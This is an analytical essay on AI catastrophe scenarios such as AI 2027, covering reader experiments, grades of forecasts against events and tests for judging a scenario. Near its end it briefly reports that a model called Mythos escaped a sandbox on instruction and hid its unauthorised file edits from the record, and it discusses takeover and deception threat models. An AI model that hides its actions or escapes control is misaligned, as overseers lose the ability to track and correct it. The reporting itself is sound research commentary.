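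The system's details helped some participants and put others off. In the first experiment, its story included cuts that delayed the participant's appointment with a specialist by 14 months. Participants gave this wait as the second most common reason both for the story working and for it failing. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that events were implausible, and one participant found them "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The system also invented a call to an aunt who had died. Detail can make a story less credible as well as less probable, though the satellite stories still changed attitudes despite these complaints.

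Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, explained little of the effect. After accounting for its effect on closeness, the machine absorbed people no more than the written story did. But the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time, so they can't be sure which caused which.

### Whether warnings make people anxious

Few experiments have directly measured fear of AI, as distinct from how close its risks feel. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports an experiment with 170 Americans. Some read a short article about social networks where AI programs talk to one another without people, and the others read about AI that serves people. The first group saw AI as more of a threat to human existence. This difference came mainly from heavy users of AI, and general anxiety about AI followed a similar pattern.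 In *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, an experiment with 314 people, stories about AI controlling humans made readers more anxious about losing their jobs.

The second result illustrates a problem with how AI anxiety is measured. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025) lists four recognised parts of AI anxiety: fear of losing one's job, fear of having to learn the technology, fear of human-like machines, and a fear that comes from overlooking how far AI depends on people. None of them is a fear that AI will kill everyone. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, uses a broader definition that includes worry about what AI means for human existence. A researcher who gives people *AI 2027* and then measures their anxiety by the four-part definition could miss the fear that the story is most likely to cause.

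Moving the date of a threat closer may not frighten people much either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people that AI able to transform the economy would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. The forecasts had little effect on people's worry about their jobs and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. However, a date is only one part of a scenario, and losing a job is a more familiar prospect than extinction.

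No one knows how long this fear lasts. Hou, Field, Kestin, Ashkinaze and their colleagues all measured reactions in the same session or straight after it. The best comparison is still the small study of *The Day After*, in which the viewers who replied three days later were no more anxious than before the film. Someone who reads a scenario once may calm down as quickly, but the public in September 2026 heard the same warning from many sources for weeks, so the comparison may not apply to them.

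### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The evidence on distraction is much stronger, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various dangers.

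The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, though it should have fallen if worries compete. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

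One result in the second experiment points the other way. People who saw the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. They then asked 4,800 new people the same question and found no fall.

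In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes extinction risk seriously welcomed the finding but objected that Hoes had announced it by referring to "sci-fi doom". The phrase makes the result a little more credible, because a researcher who describes extinction warnings that way has no obvious wish to defend them.

People can rate every risk as worrying on a scale, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Lennard's complaint was largely about this kind of public attention, so the experiments do not refute it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, sets out the steps such a complaint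 depends on. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper offers a simpler account of the first step, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

Researchers could test the public version by counting articles and parliamentary questions about biased algorithms or job losses before and after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. If there were fewer afterwards than expected from the earlier trend, that would suggest that discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects, while more would suggest that worries about AI reinforce one another.

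### The missing experiment

None of these researchers gave one group a dated story and another group the same claims as a plain risk analysis, so nobody can yet say how much of a scenario's influence comes from its form. An experimenter could write one chain of events from a published scenario both as a story, in which named people live through the events month by month, and as an analysis that lists the same steps, dates and evidence.

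An experiment that tests whether vividness affects readers must give both groups the same facts. The website Clearer Thinking gave 200 people one-sentence definitions of sixteen worries about AI, and gave another 203 people the same definitions with longer descriptions and examples. Any difference between the two groups could come from the vividness of the examples or from the extra information.

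The experiment should vary probability estimates separately from format, because risk analyses usually include them and stories usually don't. Half the readers of each version should see the authors' estimate of how likely the events are, and half should not. With a fifth group reading something unrelated, the experiment could show whether a story misleads people because of its narrative form or only because it omits the probability.

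The readers would answer three sets of questions, once straight after reading and again about six weeks later:

- **Belief:** how probable they think the whole chain of events is, and how probable an AI catastrophe is by any route. Anyone who gives the chain the higher number has committed the conjunction fallacy.
- **Fear:** how anxious they feel, on a general scale like the one that researchers used for *The Day After*, and how often they have thought about the subject since.
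- **Trust:** whether they would rely on the same authors' next forecast.

The delay matters because the three could differ. Readers of the story might be more frightened than readers of the analysis on the first day but no different after six weeks, which would mean the form mostly affects attention. If they still gave the catastrophe a higher probability after six weeks, that would support Marcus's suspicion about storytelling.

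Such a study is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, an experimenter needs about 390 people in each. If 30% drop out before the second survey, the experimenter must recruit about 560 for each of the five groups, or 2,800 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment alone.

Deciding what counts as a good result is the hardest part. *Paper Summary*, an account of an earlier study of American and Dutch readers, treats a media item about AI as effective if people afterwards rank AI higher among possible causes of human extinction. That measures persuasion, and a false warning could score as well as a true one. The experimenter should therefore also ask readers for probabilities on a dozen of the scenario's predictions that can be checked within a year, such as a test score or a company's revenue. The experimenter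 can then compare the answers with what happened to see whether the story or the analysis left its readers with more accurate expectations.

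## 2021 to 2026: checking AI scenarios against events

Some AI scenarios are now old enough for readers to compare them with what happened. The earliest is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo posted online in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, which has been public for twenty months. Its authors and several outsiders have graded it.

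### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

Kokotajlo wrote a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. An outside reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025). Of these, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's section builds on the one before.

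The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Two other reviews cover more of the essay. Scott Alexander, another co-author, listed some of the essay's errors in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the predictions with Kokotajlo year by year.

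| Prediction | What happened | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue is high enough to pay back training costs "within a year or so". | Right | The outside reader and Collier |
| In 2024, the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. | Close. One large model that year used about 3 × 10²⁵. | The outside reader |
| In 2025, developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. | Right | Collier |
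| In 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". | Right | Collier and Kokotajlo |
| In mid-2024, the United States restricts chip exports to China. | Right, but it happened in late 2022. | Astral Codex Ten |
| In 2025, AI masters Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and training on games produces useful agents. | AI played it well in 2022. Developers trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead. | Kokotajlo |
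| By 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage. | Wrong. The shortage got worse. | The outside reader and Collier |
| By 2026, AI propaganda has helped to split political groups onto separate internets. | Mostly wrong | Collier and Kokotajlo |

Graders sometimes disagreed about the same prediction because terms such as "substantially bigger" and "hype" were too vague. Kokotajlo had written that nobody would build anything substantially bigger in 2024. The outside reader considered this one of his most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The reader also marked as wrong his prediction that the hype would begin to fade that year, but someone replied that it had been "completely on the money".

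Kokotajlo told Collier that he had worked out the obvious next steps for the technology of 2021 and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. People also examine this essay because it did well, which creates a selection effect. If a hundred people had each written such a scenario with a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, about five would look impressive. But Kokotajlo described a sequence, from programs that predict text to chatbots to agents, and luck is less likely to explain that than to explain a single correct date.

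Collier found much of *AI 2027* implausible and asked how far this record should change her mind. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change, including AIs that take over AI research.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", the 2024 essay that Field gave to some experts in the survey, has a more mixed record. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and expected the US government to start a formal project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028. Those dates have not passed. Investment in AI has grown even faster than he projected. But he also expected freely downloadable models to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret, and by mid-2026 the best Chinese models of this kind were only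 about three to six months behind. This is a serious miss because he wanted companies to guard their secrets to give America a lasting lead.

Two people who graded Aschenbrenner's essay in 2026 disagreed about its worst error. One chose its treatment of downloadable models, and the other its revenue forecast. Aschenbrenner expected AI sales to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest estimate that March was $60 billion. Both graders relied heavily on Anthropic's AI, Claude, to gather the evidence, so neither was entirely independent of the AI industry.

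### The pace of *AI 2027*

The pace multiplier is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in *AI 2027*, and it shows whether events are ahead of the scenario or behind it. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

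Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, combined multipliers for all their numerical predictions and concluded in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best AI scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

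The result depends on how the grader averages. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%, as a footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average each category first and then average the categories, so that computing power would not count for nearly half the grade. Suppose the seven predictions on computing power each score 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, each score 0.53:

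- By prediction: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53) / 15 ≈ 0.75
- By category: (1 + 4 × 0.53) / 5 ≈ 0.62

They had a sensible reason for choosing the second method, since forecasters disagree less about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. The choice also lowered their grade, so it was not self-serving.

A multiplier can also shift the later dates in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months away when *AI 2027* came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21/0.65), so AI would begin taking over research in December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even these dates were too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

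By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

They were grading their own work, although they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results for others to check. Their result for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, depended on which version of the forecast they chose for comparison. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph on their website, which is what readers had seen. A reader who relied on the graph could fairly call the forecast much too fast.

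A forecast can also score low because the forecasters revised their estimate of past conditions. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, a team member said the forecast of how much AI speeds up software research scored poorly mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level, rather than because growth had been slow.

The descriptive predictions are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace, including that AI agents would impress people but remain unreliable. They admitted that one prediction, about training AIs to follow a written list of principles, had already come true when they published. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. They had also predicted that, unless users provoked them, there would be no more incidents as extreme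 as some chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, later called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted it, and Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide whether the incident counted against their prediction.

### Checks by outsiders

An online tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track; four as behind; 13 as just emerging; and nine as not yet testable. The person who runs it has no connection with the authors but uses their grades to help calibrate the ratings, so the ratings are not fully independent.

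FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the original timelines and was the most sceptical of the forecasters involved, with a median of 2032 for superhuman coders. In April 2026, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved that median to 2031, citing "an unnerving number of parallels" with the story. This shift of only one year, from a sceptical forecaster that had reviewed the evidence, is a useful check on the authors' enthusiasm.

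The parallels are loose. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" among its staff in May 2027. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Both cases treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but OpenBrain punishes its own employees, whereas the Pentagon punished a company. A generous reader could match many events to a story this detailed, and FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right.

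Graders can even match one event to two different predictions. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws without human help. FutureSearch compared this with Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025, making the event a few months late. The tracker compared it with Agent-2, which the scenario places in early 2027, and by that measure it was almost a year early.

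Numerical forecasts by other people are easier to compare with events. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress in 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
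| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Like *AI 2027*, the respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecasts were much less accurate for revenue and public opinion than for most of the tests. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis but did not choose the answers.

Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, so a year of test scores did not show which of their very different views of the next decade was more accurate. The early predictions in *AI 2027* have the same limitation. Most of them extend existing trends by a few months, which someone can do well without knowing whether AI will soon take over research.

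### Later, then earlier

After *AI 2027* came out, its authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025, because progress was slower than they had expected, and then earlier again in 2026. The table gives their median forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so good that its company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
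|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to new data, in which the time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, that judgement alone brought his date forward by about six months.

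Revisions in both directions are a good sign. When the famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen by his deadline, he extended it. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should have noticed the pattern and made a larger change sooner. But a median that moves by two years within eight months also shows that the evidence does little to settle the date. Lifland's August forecast reflected this uncertainty. He gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

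### METR's estimate and the November update

The largest revision followed a study of Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A small team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its AIs about twice as fast as before.

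Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives figures comparing progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was much less certain than the headline suggests.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
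| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

These figures come from well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they may not apply to messier work.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed that much of the removed material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and it thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had independently found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to one such cause, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and can speed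 up AI progress without AI doing the research.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, used the report to check *AI 2027*. It estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The scenario does not reach that speedup until about five months later, so events were ahead of it on this measure. This result is compatible with the August grade of 70% to 90%, which covered a wider range of predictions.

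All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also called for an industry-wide pause, so the update is part forecast and part fear appeal.

The result embarrassed their own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate was too high. Suppose a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model would then raise the probability from 4% to only 20%:

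0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2

Someone who had started at 30% would end at 72%. Lifland and colleagues decided that the model was probably wrong, which is defensible, since it had many uncertain assumptions. But they went on using the runs that matched METR's figure, discarding the rest, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. That date comes from a small minority of the runs of a model that had just failed a test. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 and do not have this problem, though several rely on the same data from Anthropic.

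Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as in *AI 2027*, and computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computers matter equally, and software progress grows with the square root of each, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple software progress. Cotra estimated a range of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find.

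Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to confirm this, but employees may not be good judges of their own speed. In April they reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, while an experiment by METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, but the gap is still large.

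Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported. The October figures deserve more weight than his general remark, although things could have changed in the month or two between them. Anthropic may also be ahead. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, based on all developers' models, would fit that explanation, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low.

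Others accepted the direction of the update but not its size. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no change in the trend. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely, but only Anthropic and those it invites can test them. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that small errors in measuring acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date.

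### The ending remains untested

The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same events until the committee votes in the autumn of 2027. If everything before the vote happened on schedule, that would be equally good evidence for the ending in which humanity survives and the one in which it dies out.

Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities can still raise a reader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because the catastrophe requires rapid progress. Suppose a reader assigns a 60% chance to slow progress, 30% to rapid progress that ends safely and 10% to rapid progress that ends in catastrophe. AI then passes a series of tests that it was four times as likely to pass under rapid progress as under slow progress. The probabilities become about 27%, 55% and 18%. The probability of catastrophe has almost doubled, but rapid progress is still three times as likely to end safely as in catastrophe,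 because the test results were equally likely in both cases.

To change that ratio, the reader needs evidence about what advanced AIs will try to do and whether people can control them. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that an AI has the right goals until something goes badly wrong.

Tests in 2026 provided a little evidence of this kind. FutureSearch recounts that researchers told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it succeeded and emailed one of them. This shows that Mythos could escape, but not that it would try to without instructions. In another test, it edited files it was not supposed to change and then, without being told to, hid the edits from the record. That is closer to the deception in *AI 2027*, but far short of Agent-4's long-running plot.

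## Tests a reader can apply to a catastrophe scenario

Readers have to decide how seriously to take *AI 2027*, or any other scenario, before they can know whether its ending will come true. They can do this by examining the reasoning behind that ending. Researchers on scenario planning have proposed criteria that help with part of this task.

### What planners look for

Planners commonly want a scenario to be plausible, consistent and traceable. A consistent scenario doesn't contradict itself. In a traceable one, a reader can follow each claim back to a source or a stated assumption. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies. It cites a 2014 paper by Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin, who study scenario planning, for the importance of plausibility and consistency.

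It is fairly easy to check whether a scenario is consistent. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities did this when he asked who would buy everything produced by the shrinking economy in Citrini's scenario. But consistency doesn't make a scenario likely, since a good novel is consistent too.

Plausibility is harder to define. Ricarda Schmidt-Scheele called it an "unexplored criterion" in the subtitle of a 2020 book, although planners had relied on it for decades. It also depends on the reader. Before 1914 many army officers would have found a short war more plausible than the long one Jan Bloch predicted. In the experiment on house prices and COVID-19 deaths, asking people for "plausible" values hardly widened their thinking compared with asking for "probable" ones.

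*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, is a good model of traceability. Its five scenarios range from a collapse of interest in AI to an intelligence explosion. CFG also published an account of how its team built the scenarios and a separate collection of background evidence. A reader can use these to find out where a claim came from, though it may have come from a guess.

Even a scenario that meets all these criteria leaves out most possible futures. Barnett and colleagues quote Selin's warning that scenarios "are always selective and political", however neutral their authors try to be.

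No study seems to have tested whether scenarios that meet the criteria come true more often than others. Researchers have had little reason to run one, because most don't write scenarios to predict anything. Barnett and colleagues found five main purposes in the papers they reviewed, including learning what users need and provoking ethical reflection. Only one, anticipating threats and risks, is close to forecasting. In a proper test, judges would score many scenarios before anyone knew the outcomes, and researchers would check the results several years later.

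### Eight questions to ask

Someone deciding how far to believe a scenario needs to ask about more than how good the story is. The questions below start with the kind of claim the scenario makes, because that determines how much the other answers matter. Nobody has shown that readers who ask these questions judge scenarios more accurately, but each one guards against a mistake that readers or authors have made.

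1. What kind of claim is the author making? Barnett and colleagues describe a common division into predictive, explorative and normative scenarios, which address "What will happen?", "What can happen?" and "How can a specific target be reached?" Authors often move between these kinds of claim, so a label on the first page may not fit the rest.

2. Which steps does the ending depend on? A reader can find out by removing details one at a time. Without the drones, the AI in the disastrous ending of *AI 2027* would still kill almost everyone. Without goals of its own, it would have no reason to. Removing a step isn't always fatal to the story, because something else might do the same job. If China had not stolen Agent-2, for example, an American rival might still have made OpenBrain afraid to pause.

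3. What evidence supports each step apart from the story? One way to check is to state the evidence without mentioning a character. The fourfold annual growth in computing power passes this check. The president's reaction to a briefing on Agent-3 does not, because the authors made it up. Good data on computing power also can't compensate for a lack of data on what advanced AIs will want. But a new technology has no track record, so thin evidence leaves a step uncertain and does not refute it.

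4. Are the predictions resolvable? Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. A forecaster who promises "human-level AI" without defining it could therefore choose between dates 69 years apart. But the predictions that come due first may reveal little about the ending.

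5. Could someone write an equally detailed story with a different ending? People who plan around a single scenario are more likely to stay anchored to their first estimate, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020). For GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's science office combined six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations. A rival story shows that detail alone doesn't favour one ending, but it doesn't make the two endings equally likely. Rivals may also share assumptions. CFG's team, for instance, sought informal feedback from the people behind other AI scenarios, including *AI 2027*.

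6. What do comparable past cases suggest? American share prices have fallen by 38% or more five or six times in the past century, depending on how one counts the 1930s. That gives a starting estimate of roughly one in ten for such a fall beginning in any period of 20 months, whatever the cause. Linas compared the Citrini memo with past economic change and concluded that it would require a transformation 10 to 12 times as fast as any precedent. Such figures depend on which cases count as comparable. If AI really can do every new job it creates, earlier technologies are a poor guide.

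7. What does the author gain if readers believe the story? Chesney wanted a better army, and Harmsworth wanted to sell newspapers. A motive matters most where readers have to rely on the author's judgement because they can't check the evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence can cost knowledge, however, as METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only with the company's cooperation. A motive also doesn't make a claim false, and critics have motives too.

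8. Does the author publish errors? The team behind the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, grades its predictions in public. Of 69 that it made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48%, or 57% with half marks for the partly right ones. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, the team scored 75% on what companies would do but only 38% on geopolitics and on investment, though it had made just four predictions about each. This is a warning for catastrophe scenarios, which often depend on governments and markets. The team does its own grading, and candour about errors is not the same as skill.

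An author's complete record matters more than one famous success. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog recalled that some people who predicted the 2008 financial crash gained an audience, then lost it when the public noticed that they predicted a crash every year. If markets crash in one year out of ten, someone who predicts a crash every year will be right about every crash but wrong in the other nine years.

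### Long chains and many routes

Suppose that a catastrophe needs eight steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

Every step is likely, yet the story fails about five times out of six.

The words "if all the earlier ones have happened" are essential. Suppose that a reader instead gives each step 80% on its own, without considering the others, and that every step is more likely if AI progress is fast. Fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each step has a 95% chance if progress is fast and 65% if it is slow, which averages 80%. The chance of all eight is then:

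(0.95⁸ + 0.65⁸) / 2 ≈ 0.35

This is twice the earlier figure. Anyone who has watched seven of the steps happen has good reason to think that progress is fast, and should give the eighth a probability of about 93%. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. If an early accident with AI leads governments to regulate it strictly, later steps become less likely, and the chance of the full chain may be well below 17%.

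Critics can make a story look less likely than it is by dividing it into more steps without raising the probability of each one. Sixteen steps at 80% each have a combined probability of less than 3%. But dividing a step doesn't change its overall probability. If a critic splits an 80% step into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. The probabilities that Gary Marcus made up for eight steps in *AI 2027* are useful only if he chose each one assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

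Defenders of a scenario have another reply, which is that many stories can share an ending. Suppose there are five independent routes to the same catastrophe, each with a 17% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 minus the chance that all five fail:

1 − (1 − 0.168)⁵ ≈ 0.60

So each story is improbable, but the catastrophe is more likely than not. This result also depends on how the routes are related.

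| Relation between the five routes | Chance of catastrophe by at least one |
|---|---|
| They are really one route, and all happen or fail together. | 17% |
| They share their first four steps and are independent after that. | 38% |
| They are fully independent. | 60% |
| No two of them can happen together. | 84% |

The four shared steps have a 41% chance of all happening (0.8⁴). Each route's remaining four steps also have a 41% chance of all happening, so once the shared steps have happened, there is a 93% chance that at least one route is completed. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.93 gives the 38%.

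In most stories of AI catastrophe, companies build AI that is far more capable than people and then fail to control it, whether the AI goes on to use a plague, drones or something else. Treating the stories as independent exaggerates the danger because they share these steps. The shared steps also matter for prevention. Halving the chance that they all happen would halve the total probability from 38% to 19%, whereas blocking one of the five endings would barely change it.

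A single story has a 17% chance in every row of the table, while the chance of the catastrophe ranges from 17% to 84%. Showing that one story is improbable therefore doesn't settle how probable the catastrophe is. A defender who appeals to other routes still has to describe them, support their steps with evidence and say how much they overlap.

### Writing a scenario to test a policy

Scenarios can also test proposed remedies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer introduces the policy, repeatedly asks what would happen next, and checks whether the people and governments in the story act in their own interests. If the policy succeeds only because a rival government ignores an obvious chance to cheat, the writer has found a weakness in the policy.

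The team found a gap in its own plan while drafting what became its recommendation for the United States and China. It wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had superhuman coders, then realised that each would need ways to verify that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and also changed its real policy priorities. This result is specific and useful, but it is a single, self-reported case. Nobody has compared policies that went through this exercise with similar ones that did not.

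The AI Futures Project's discussion of laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause is another example of how much the result depends on the choice of story. In *AI 2027*, such a law does little good because OpenBrain must either keep using an AI it distrusts or lose its lead to China. Someone worried mainly about criminals misusing AI would choose a different story, in which courts still exist and companies have reason to fear them. The team accepts this and argues that writing down both stories would at least show what the two sides disagree about.

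One reader objected that leaders do not reliably follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. The team replied that relying on a major government to act against its incentives counts against a plan, though the plan's author may be able to show that the government will act that way. This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the plan's author.

Passing the test proves little, because a determined author can write a happy ending for almost any policy. The AI Futures Project compares such a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but can't treat as a guarantee of a good building. The team acknowledges that scenario writers may become more confident while glossing over what they don't understand, and may overestimate the chance of a future they have described "in painstaking detail". Carroll's students similarly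 overestimated the chance of an election result after merely imagining it.

A policy should work in more than one scenario. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures, since neither AI experts nor forecasters can reliably predict which will happen. Sarma and colleagues add that a 20% forecast of some event is little help to officials who don't know whether their actions would change it. They want forecasts that estimate the probability under different policies. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

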